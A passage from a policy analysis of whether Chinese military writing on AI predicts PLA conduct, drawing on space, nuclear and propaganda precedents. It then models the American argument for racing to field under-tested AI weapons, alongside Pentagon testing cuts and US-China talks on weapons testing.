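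A month later, in a commentary of 16 June, the newspaper proposed a remedy. According to Takshashila Institution's *Interest Groups as Iterative Units*, the commentary called for information to flow smoothly between troops and research institutes, so that developers hear quickly about problems in training and can improve the equipment. This suits software, which engineers can update after delivery. But it also means that units would hold the weapons while faults were still being discovered, and the PLA might have to fight before engineers had fixed them.

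## How well earlier PLA writing predicted PLA conduct

Few AI weapons have been in Chinese service long enough for anyone to compare the warnings about them with what the PLA then did. Older weapons allow a rough comparison, because Chinese diplomats and officers wrote for years about weapons in space, the custody of nuclear warheads and the speed of nuclear retaliation, and outsiders later learned at least part of what China did.

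### A ban on space weapons, then a test

On 27 June 2002 China and Russia gave the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body where states negotiate arms treaties, a working paper proposing a treaty against weapons in space. Hu Xiaodi, China's disarmament ambassador, said Vietnam, Indonesia, Belarus and Zimbabwe were co-sponsoring it (SpaceNews, 2002). In March 2005 another Chinese diplomat, Li Daoyu, called preventing an arms race in space "an urgent task with no time to delay" in the title of his chapter in UNIDIR's *Safeguarding Space Security*, a UN conference volume. Russia was still promoting the joint proposal in June 2006 (UN Geneva, *Conference on Disarmament Holds Discussion on Importance of Preventing an Arms Race*, 2006).

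Seven months later, on 11 January 2007, China launched a ballistic missile from the Xichang space centre in Sichuan. Within minutes, the missile had released a device that struck and destroyed an ageing Chinese weather satellite at an altitude of 864 kilometres, according to *Punching the U.S. Military's "Soft Ribs"* (2007), a policy brief from the Carnegie Endowment. Washington had monitored China's earlier tests in silence. China told nobody about the tests and said nothing for days after the hit, according to a February 2007 Carnegie commentary.

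The diplomats' alarm was a bad predictor of China's conduct, although a close reader of their proposal might not have been surprised by the test. The proposal mainly required states not to put weapons in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. A missile that is launched from Sichuan and hits its target minutes later does not go into orbit, so China could build and test one without breaking the rule it was proposing. The proposal also covered the threat or use of force against objects in space, but China could say that destroying its own satellite was neither. In February 2008 China and Russia submitted a full draft treaty with the same two aims, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and Russia jointly submitted the draft Treaty on PPWT* (2008).

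The diplomats may have meant what they said and not known about the test. According to Carnegie's commentary, China's handling of the test "strongly suggests" that its Foreign Ministry knew nothing about it. Saunders and Lutes, in *China's ASAT Test*, thought senior leaders had almost certainly approved the programme, and attributed the clumsy response to poor coordination, perhaps because of secrecy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Motives and Implications Behind China's ASAT Test* describes a possible precedent from November 2004. Interviews in Beijing suggested that the navy had sent a nuclear submarine through Japanese waters without first telling the ministry.

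Officials responsible for armaments also had their own reasons for wanting the weapon. In a talk the Carnegie Endowment summarized in November 2007, Jeffrey Lewis and Gregory Kulacki reported that Chinese technologists had presented it as part of a general effort to improve military capabilities in space. Many Chinese thought the test was a mistake that had harmed China's security.

After the test, China's public position seems to have discouraged another conspicuous one that would scatter debris. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) notes that China has not destroyed another satellite with a missile, probably to avoid a backlash and to stay consistent with its claim to be a responsible spacefaring nation. But China still has the missiles and probably intends to build ones that can reach satellites in every orbit. Even its narrow promise about orbit is in doubt,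 because in 2022 a Chinese satellite with robotic arms towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way, and the Department thinks such satellites could also degrade American ones.

### Warheads kept apart from missiles

China's promises about nuclear weapons have a much better record. On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China declared that it would never use nuclear weapons first. In *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert*, a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Kulacki (2016) explains that Zhou Enlai drafted the statement mainly for non-nuclear states, whose votes China wanted at the UN. Mao Zedong and Zhou planned to use the weapons only in retaliation, so they saw no need to keep missiles ready to fire. They also believed that keeping the weapons off alert would improve China's international standing.

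Chinese military textbooks and histories describe the same priorities. Cunningham (2024) studied them and found that only top civilian and military leaders may authorize nuclear use. Since the 1960s, China has therefore put preventing unauthorized launches ("negative control") ahead of ensuring that weapons fire when ordered ("positive control").

The PLA's practice matched these texts for decades. *Chinese Military Strategy* (Kulacki, 2017) described how separate commands held the warheads and the missiles, and how crews trained to bring them together after an attack. The PLA keeps most warheads in regional stores and a hardened central store in the Qinling mountains. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) estimates that China now has about 620 warheads and still stores nearly all of them apart from their launchers.

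American officials think part of the force may no longer store its warheads apart from its missiles. According to the Pentagon's 2024 report, China keeps some units at heightened readiness and the rest in "peacetime status with separated launchers, missiles, and warheads". The 2025 report said the PLA had probably loaded intercontinental missiles into more than 100 silos in its three new fields. That doesn't show whether the warheads are still stored separately, because a silo can hold a missile without a warhead.

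Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, but they found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. Crews could have loaded missiles between images. Some American officials have told them that Chinese submarines carry warheads on patrol, but nobody has confirmed this. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that Xi would hand warheads to the military in normal times after purging so many of its commanders. More than 60 years after China's first nuclear test, the old texts therefore probably still describe most of the arsenal, but perhaps not all of it.

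### Launch on warning

A country that launches on warning fires its missiles after its sensors detect an enemy launch but before the enemy's warheads land. Mao and Zhou made no visible preparations to do this. In December 2012, a week after Xi visited the missile force, then called the Second Artillery, its commander and political commissar published an article urging the force to "maintain a high alert level". Kulacki reports that Chinese nuclear specialists wondered whether the two men were attributing to the new leader something he had not said.

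A year later the Academy of Military Sciences published a new edition of the *Science of Military Strategy*, which said that, when conditions allow and when necessary, China "can" fire back after confirming an enemy nuclear launch but before the warheads explode. An internal military text of November 2014 mentioned plans for experimental early-warning satellites.

In 2017 some of the book's authors told Kulacki that by "can" they had meant that launching on warning would not break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They had not meant that China was able to launch on warning or intended to. They had written for China's defence establishment and political leaders, and had not considered how foreigners would read the sentence.

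China began building the three silo fields in March 2020, just over six years after the book appeared. In a November 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander launched on the spot instead of moving his troops away. The account doesn't specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession.

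Kristensen and colleagues don't think this proves that China has formally adopted launch on warning. Rapid launch could also help the force disperse and survive a surprise attack. In April 2026 the Chinese government still described a "moderate" level of alert in peacetime and a counterstrike if the country "suffers a nuclear attack". The specialists therefore wrote about launch on warning well before China had the equipment for it, and possibly before it became policy, though outsiders can't yet confirm that it has.

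The Pentagon's account is also not fully independent of the book, because American analysts read the same Chinese texts. Kristensen and colleagues warn that reports on China's arsenal sometimes build on each other's estimates without the reader knowing. The silos are better evidence, since anyone with satellite images can count them. According to War on the Rocks, many of the 2025 report's data stop in late 2024 or early 2025, so those data can't show what has changed since.

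The specialists were much worse at predicting the size of China's nuclear arsenal. The 2013 text predicted growing international pressure on the modernization of China's "limited" force, and in 2016 Chinese analysts still said any increase in missiles would be modest. China then had well under 300 warheads. It has since roughly doubled that number and built or started about 350 silos. American forecasters were also wrong. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s.

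*The Science of Second Artillery Operations*, an earlier text from the missile force, indicated that China might put its nuclear forces on alert if the United States attacked targets such as large dams or nuclear power plants with conventional weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) noted that the 2013 book appears to exclude this idea, so it may no longer be part of Chinese strategy. An analyst who had relied on the earlier text would have had a forecast that was specific and came from experts but was apparently out of date.

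### The officers who called for war

In a two-part study for the Jamestown Foundation (2013), Andrew Chubb, then a doctoral student, asked whether the most aggressive PLA commentators reflect policy. He traced the careers of officers such as Luo Yuan, a retired major general; Dai Xu, an air force colonel; and Zhang Zhaozhong, a rear admiral. None had been a senior commander. Their backgrounds were in academia, intelligence and propaganda, and Chinese media called Luo and Dai "external propaganda experts". Zhang told a reporter that "talking differently from the party center is impossible".

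Chubb concluded that the hawks' remarks were propaganda and did not reveal intentions or factional disputes. Luo himself compared China's hawks and doves to opera singers in different masks, and said the top leadership should design the hawks' role.

The events of 2012 fit this conclusion. When Chinese and Philippine ships confronted each other at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef, Luo urged the government to send the military to occupy it. China instead combined economic and diplomatic pressure with talk of war in the media until the Philippine ships left. Luo also proposed using the Diaoyu islands, which Japan controls and calls the Senkakus, as a target range. China sent patrol boats into the surrounding waters on more than 50 days instead. Chubb argues in his second article that the threats helped China get its way without fighting, though he calls for more research on how much influence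 they had.

A reader who took the hawks literally would therefore have predicted a war, while one who ignored them would have missed how firmly China meant to press its claims. Chubb also found that the Party's propaganda department had argued by 2003 that domestic propaganda should count as external, because so many foreigners read Chinese media. The fact that an article is in Chinese is therefore weaker evidence that it was written for a domestic audience.

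### What the better forecasts had in common

| Writing | Who stood behind it | Main readers | What China then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals to ban weapons in space, 2002–06 | Diplomats | Foreign governments | Destroyed a satellite within five years |
| No first use and central control, since the 1960s | Mao, Zhou and their successors | Foreign governments and the PLA | Kept most warheads apart from missiles for decades |
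| Launch on warning, 2013 | Academy of Military Sciences | Defence establishment and leaders | Built much of the equipment within 11 years |
| Nuclear alert after conventional attacks | Missile force specialists | Probably officers | Apparently dropped the idea by 2013 |
| Calls for war, 2012 | Commentators with propaganda roles | The public at home and abroad | Used pressure and patrols, without an attack |

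**Authority** mattered most when the people making the promise also controlled the weapon. Mao and Zhou could order warheads kept off missiles, but the ambassador in Geneva could not stop a missile test. Rank and employer are less reliable guides. Luo was a general who had spent most of his career at the academy that published the 2013 book, but he was performing on television, while the book was an institutional assessment for decision-makers. Even experts may know little. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* cites Tong Zhao, a specialist, as saying that many top Chinese officials are "in the dark" about nuclear strategy.

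Who a statement was written for mattered less than one might expect. China's 1964 no-first-use promise was meant for foreigners, and China has kept it as far as anyone knows. The promise was easy to keep because Mao and Zhou saw no use for nuclear weapons except retaliation.

Specific wording helped predict conduct, but mainly by showing what China had left itself free to do. The space proposal did not rule out missiles launched from the ground. The word "can" in the 2013 book allowed for a faster launch without breaking an old promise.

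Party control explains why China long kept warheads separate from missiles better than it explains the PLA's later move towards launch on warning. That posture leaves leaders only minutes to decide, and it works best if warheads are already on the missiles. The PLA made the move after its strategists began to fear that American missile defences and precision weapons could prevent China from retaliating. Party control seems to have been a strong restraint until it threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless.

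These patterns rest on very few cases, chosen partly with hindsight. Analysts remember the passage on launch on warning because silos later appeared. A fairer test would list every recommendation in one edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* and count how many the PLA carried out. Even three correct forecasts out of three would be weak evidence, since a source that is right 37 percent of the time would get all three right about once in 20 tries (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The two nuclear cases also involve the same missile force, so they are not independent.

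### Applying the record to AI

China's diplomatic papers on military AI most resemble its space proposals. Diplomats who don't command the PLA wrote both, and the ban they proposed on autonomous weapons is as narrow as the ban on weapons in orbit. The space case suggests that China will comply with the wording of a ban and field any weapon it doesn't cover.

The PLA's insistence on a human commander resembles nuclear custody, since both suit a Party that wants to control its army. But the Party can enforce custody by locking a few hundred warheads in a mountain, whereas the PLA may have thousands of drones, each carrying its explosive and software together. Nuclear retaliation can also wait, while the PLA wants AI largely for speed. Human control will therefore probably last longest for scarce weapons such as long-range missiles, and be weakest for cheap drones that must keep fighting when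 the enemy jams their links.

The change may come through redefining a term, as it did with "can". Some PLA authors already accept a weapon that acts without approval, as long as a commander could still stop it. If a future edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* stated that a swarm attacking while out of contact with its commander "can" be consistent with human control, that would deserve more attention than another decade of articles repeating that the commander decides.

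None of these cases resembles the engineers' complaints about testing, because none is about whether software works. The closest is a mechanical fault. In early 2024 American intelligence reportedly found that corruption had left some of the new silos with lids that would keep missiles from launching effectively. That spring Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos in one field, and they think the covers hid repairs.

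If the intelligence was right, the strictest central control in the PLA had not prevented basic defects in the silos for its most important weapons. The force may have found the fault before it loaded the missiles; nobody outside knows when loading began. But opening a lid is a simple test, while finding out how often a drone mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle takes thousands of trials, and the result is much easier to falsify.

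## What each reading means for the racing argument

American planners also have reason to care whether Chinese software can tell a bus from an armoured vehicle, because the case for fielding American AI weapons quickly depends partly on the answer. This racing argument has three premises:

- China will field AI weapons that it has not tested properly.
- Those weapons will work well enough to give China an advantage.
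- The United States does better by matching them early than by testing its own for longer.

The racing argument fails if China waits to field its weapons, because the United States then has nothing to match. It also fails if China's weapons don't work, because they give China no advantage to cancel. If the American weapons are unready too, rushing them to the troops only adds American failures to the Chinese ones.

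### "Speed wins"

The most authoritative American version of the racing argument is the AI strategy memo issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense. The department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, predicted a long race in military AI and concluded that "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means how well a system's behavior matches what people want.

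His view of testing is less clear. He told the department to eliminate "blockers" to a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification", which literally means removing obstacles to testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he counts testing among the policies that slow the department down. He also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he wants the newest commercial AI models in service within 30 days of their public release.

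Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the same case, saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

In the memo, Hegseth assumes a race and says the United States is ahead, but he doesn't name China or argue that any rival will field under-tested weapons that work. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promises to "extend our lead". A country that leads usually has more time to finish its trials, unless its lead would disappear in the meantime. Much of the strategy concerns office and planning software, where a mistake usually does less harm than in a weapon, though it also covers drone swarms and software for carrying out strikes.

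### Fewer people to check the trials

Hegseth had already cut back the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees weapons trials and reports to the secretary and Congress. The armed services run most of the trials themselves. According to a letter to Hegseth from two Democratic lawmakers (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests.

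In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that impeded the rapid deployment of the best systems. Counts of the staff before the cuts differ. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The lawmakers' letter gives a starting figure of 126, and Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees. All three sources report 30 civilians after the cuts.

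The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff told GAO that this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. People who have lost colleagues have a motive to say so, but GAO also judged that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity.

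Former officials told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. This is plausible where a service tests its own weapons well. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money (Terrill 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

Oversight is thinnest on the fast route for buying weapons, which skips some of the usual steps. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). The office's staff fear that the services could use the route to avoid some trials.

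In October 2026 GAO reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on six had identified risks in operational use, and four officials said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division that promotes the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

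An American planner therefore can't take it for granted that his own weapon will work, and fewer independent people are now checking.

### How the readings change the premises

| Premise | Restraint | Advocacy | Signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will field under-tested weapons | Weaker, while the caution lasts | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Those weapons will work | Weaker, if the warnings are accurate | Weaker, if the warnings are accurate | Unchanged |
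| Matching early beats testing longer | Weaker where American weapons share the faults | Weaker where American weapons share the faults | Unchanged |

If the caution is real restraint, China will field fewer AI weapons and field them later, but they will probably work better. The United States would still have to compete with them, but it would have time to test its own.

If the warnings are bids for research money, they are weak evidence of when the PLA will field anything. But an engineer who wants a grant to fix a drone's target recognition may be right that it fails in cluttered scenes. His diagnosis weakens the premise that Chinese weapons will work, though how much depends on how far he exaggerates.

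If China's cautious statements are signaling, they neither weaken nor strengthen the racing argument, because statements written for foreigners carry almost no information about Chinese weapons. Insincere diplomacy wouldn't show that China is rushing, since a careful China would send diplomats to make much the same speeches.

Many of the Chinese complaints, such as the impossibility of testing for every situation, also apply to American weapons. Data may be an exception, since Hegseth claims an advantage from two decades of military and intelligence operations that "no other military can replicate". But data from fighting insurgents may be of little use against a modern navy.

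### When early fielding pays

Invented numbers can show how the premises combine. Suppose that if the United States fields a weapon early, it loses 4 units through accidents, wasted money and lost trust, whatever China does. It gains 10 units, by cancelling a Chinese advantage, only if China fields early and its weapons work. Call the probability that China fields early *p*, and the probability that its early weapons work *q*. On average, the United States gains from fielding early when 10 × *p* × *q* is more than 4, so *p* × *q* must exceed 0.4.

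| Chance that China's early weapons work | Chance of early Chinese fielding above which racing pays |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | Never |
| 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 90% | 44% |

The earlier worked example forecast a 56 percent chance that the PLA applies a strict standard, which leaves about a 44 percent chance that it fields weapons early. The 44 percent may be too high, because a military with lax standards can still be slow to field weapons. Under that forecast, racing is worthwhile only if China's under-tested weapons have at least about a 91 percent chance of working.

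In the same example, each reading has its own invented chance of early fielding. If the caution is restraint, that chance is 20 percent, and racing is never worthwhile. If it is advocacy, the chance is 50 percent, and racing is worthwhile only if the weapons have at least an 80 percent chance of working. If it is signaling, the chance of early fielding is 70 percent, and the weapons need at least a 57 percent chance of working.

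The simple model also assumes that the American weapon works. If instead both countries' early weapons have the same chance *q* of working, early fielding is worthwhile only when 10 × *p* × *q* × *q* is more than 4. If *q* is 90 percent, China must be at least 49 percent likely to field early, and if *q* is 70 percent, at least 82 percent likely. If *q* is below about 63 percent, racing isn't worthwhile even if China is certain to field early. A planner who thinks that Chinese weapons would work without thorough testing but American ones would not needs a reason for the difference.

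### What the model leaves out

Other changes move the threshold a long way in both directions. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the original example.

| Change | Racing pays when *p* × *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.40 |
| The United States gains 3 units even when China has no working early weapon | 0.14 |
| Learning from use cuts the cost of early fielding from 4 units to 2 | 0.20 |
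| A Chinese advantage would cost 40 units instead of 10 | 0.10 |
| Early fielding adds a 2 percent chance of an accident that costs 200 units | 0.80 |

The 3 units are a first-mover gain. For example, an American swarm might deter China even if China had no swarm of its own. But that also requires the swarm to work, or at least China to believe that it does.

The most practical argument for speed is that militaries learn by using their tools. Hegseth wants operators to have AI tools early and send feedback "within days not years". The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a strategy paper that proposes measuring how long it takes to go from capturing new data to responding militarily. According to the paper, the force that learns and adapts fastest will dominate a drawn-out conflict.

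That claim is weaker for a short war, which might end before either side has learned much. Peacetime users can discover that software is slow or confusing, but not how it performs under an enemy's jamming. Learning also depends on someone recording the faults. If weapons reach units with undocumented shortfalls, as the testing office's staff fear, operators may learn about them only in battle.

### The best replies from those who favour speed

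**War may end the caution.** Even if the PLA insists on long trials in peacetime, it may skip them once it starts losing ships. A peacetime forecast would then understate the chance of early fielding, however sincere Chinese military writers are. American forces could also relax their standards in a war, but only if the weapons existed and troops had trained with them. This is a good reason to build drones and train units early, but a weaker reason to turn on autonomous targeting before trials are finished, because a unit can load new software much faster than a factory can build drones.

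**Leaders may overrule the experts.** None of the Chinese authors decides when a weapon enters service, and Xi could order the PLA to field one that its testers distrust. That would make early fielding more likely, but it wouldn't fix a flaw such as target recognition that fails in clutter. The engineers' warnings would therefore matter more for judging how dangerous the weapon was.

**One wrong guess may do more harm than the other.** If the United States tests for an extra year and China doesn't rush, the United States loses a year. If China does rush and its weapons work, the United States might lose a war over Taiwan. The table's 40-unit row represents this view. With those stakes, racing is the better choice even at the 20 percent chance of early fielding assigned to the restraint reading, provided the Chinese weapons have a better than even chance of working. But a planner who accepts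 those stakes would race under all three readings, so what Chinese officers write would matter little to the decision.

Rushing can also go badly wrong. An American drone that attacked a Chinese ship by mistake could start the war it was meant to deter. The last row shows that even a small chance of a very harmful accident can double the threshold. Counting only the worst result of waiting, or only the worst result of rushing, decides the answer in advance.

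**Speed doesn't have to mean less testing.** CSET, which takes a more moderate view, thinks the PLA's fast buying of prototypes should push American leaders to reform how they buy weapons. It recommends rapid experimentation together with "responsible AI adoption". An army can try ten prototypes in a year and still reject nine. According to the lawmakers' letter, GAO recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon involve testers early, and linked this and other leading practices to delivering weapons on schedules that suit their users. Finding a design flaw before production starts saves time. To the extent that this works, planners don't have to choose between matching China early and testing properly.

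### Accidents and arms races

Writers on arms races object that racing changes the rival's behaviour. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* draws on a 2019 essay by Paul Scharre, the American analyst whose book PLA researchers reviewed. To gain a first-mover advantage, states may shorten testing and deploy AI weapons before they understand them. If that appears to succeed, other states copy it, which raises the risk for everyone and shrinks the first mover's advantage.

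The break-even example treats China's behaviour as fixed, but it may depend on what the United States does. The decision should rest on how likely China is to field early if the United States waits. Since January 2026, however, American analysts have been observing how China behaves when it knows Hegseth's strategy. Suppose China would be 40 percent likely to rush if the United States waited and 70 percent likely if it raced, and that its early weapons work 90 percent of the time. If the United States waits, the chance that China fields early weapons that work is 0.36, which is below the threshold, so the United States should wait. An analyst who observes China during the race would calculate 0.63 and wrongly conclude that the race had been justified.

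In its 2020 study, CSET advised the United States to preserve its lead while minimizing the impulse to race toward "unpredictable, unproven weapons systems", but admitted that nobody knows whether China would hold back if the United States did. There is better evidence that American progress speeds China up, because Chinese authors often cite the gap with the United States as a reason to accelerate. There is therefore some evidence for trying to avoid provoking a race, but very little for expecting China to follow an American example of restraint.

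### How Chinese authors read American rules

Chinese military writers follow American practice closely. Of the 140 articles examined in *The US Factor*, 90 mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. China's national AI plan of July 2017 came after two White House reports on AI from 2016, and some foreign analysts found considerable similarities between them. *The US Factor* concludes that good American rules could therefore influence China. But the examples of copying mostly concern ambitions and weapons projects, and the articles stop in 2022.

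The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures. It requires testing, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents. The directive does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite such a rule (Horowitz 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A Chinese author who made the same mistake would think American rules are stricter than they are, and might see an American weapon that complies with the directive as proof that Washington breaks its own rules.

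He could also reasonably doubt that the directive will last. It is department policy, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive parts of it. Hegseth's strategy doesn't mention the directive, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy.

Chinese institutions have followed these changes. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) discusses the limits on American military AI after eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed in May to put their models on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Hegseth's strategy had required contracts to allow "any lawful use". American demands for unrestricted use also prompted the question that Jiang Bin, the spokesman for China's defence ministry, answered in March, according to Xinhua.

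A Chinese planner can also use the racing argument, and he has better evidence than his American counterpart. He can read a signed order to move faster and see that the Pentagon has cut its testing office. If he thinks the United States is 90 percent likely to field early and that half its early weapons will work, the product is 0.45. With the same losses and gains as in the American example, China should race. Chinese experts also tend to overestimate American military AI, which would push the figure higher.

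This probably weakens the cautious voices in the PLA. An officer who wants another year of jamming trials now has to explain why the PLA should wait when the Americans say speed wins. A well-publicized American accident would help his case, much as American drone strikes that killed civilians helped the writer who defended human control in *PLA Daily* in 2021. An American success with a lightly tested weapon would hurt his case. The evidence for this effect is indirect because the Chinese articles that use the American lead to argue for speed predate Hegseth's strategy.

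### What talks about testing could reveal

In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing and agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Tsinghua's security centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington had held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, and each had published three studies of AI terms. Agreed definitions would help, because both countries could promise "human control" of a weapon and mean different things by it. CSET doubts that the governments will make binding commitments, but thinks talks about software that advises commanders could establish minimum technical standards.

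The two militaries could answer some questions about testing without giving away how well a particular weapon works:

- Does anyone outside the programme office see the trial results before a weapon enters service?
- Do the trials include jamming and deception?
- How do testers measure whether a swarm obeys an order to stop?
- Does a software update go through new trials?

China could invent reassuring answers, so the details would matter more than the assurances. Officers who run trials can explain how they choose test conditions and what they do after a failure, but diplomats with prepared statements usually can't. China's choice of delegates would therefore be informative. The two sides could also test the same civilian image-recognition program by their own methods and compare how they reached their scores. That would show whether Chinese testers use images the program wasn't trained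 on and count false alarms, though not whether a programme office acts on their findings.

Chinese officials would expect answers in return. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon's testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the lawmakers' letter. The reports described serious faults in American weapons, which made them useful to Chinese intelligence, but they were also public evidence that the United States looked for faults before sending weapons to its troops. American negotiators would find it easier to ask about Chinese trials if the reports were available again.

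Talks would mostly change the estimate of how likely China is to field a weapon early, and how much that matters depends on the weapon. Suppose an American planner puts that chance at 85 percent for a weapon with a 50 percent chance of working. Multiplying the two gives 0.425, which is high enough to favour racing in the original example. If the talks persuade him that PLA testers can delay a weapon, and he lowers the chance of early fielding to 70 percent, the product falls to 0.35 and he should wait. For a simpler weapon with a 90 percent chance of working, the same revision gives 0.63, and he would still race.
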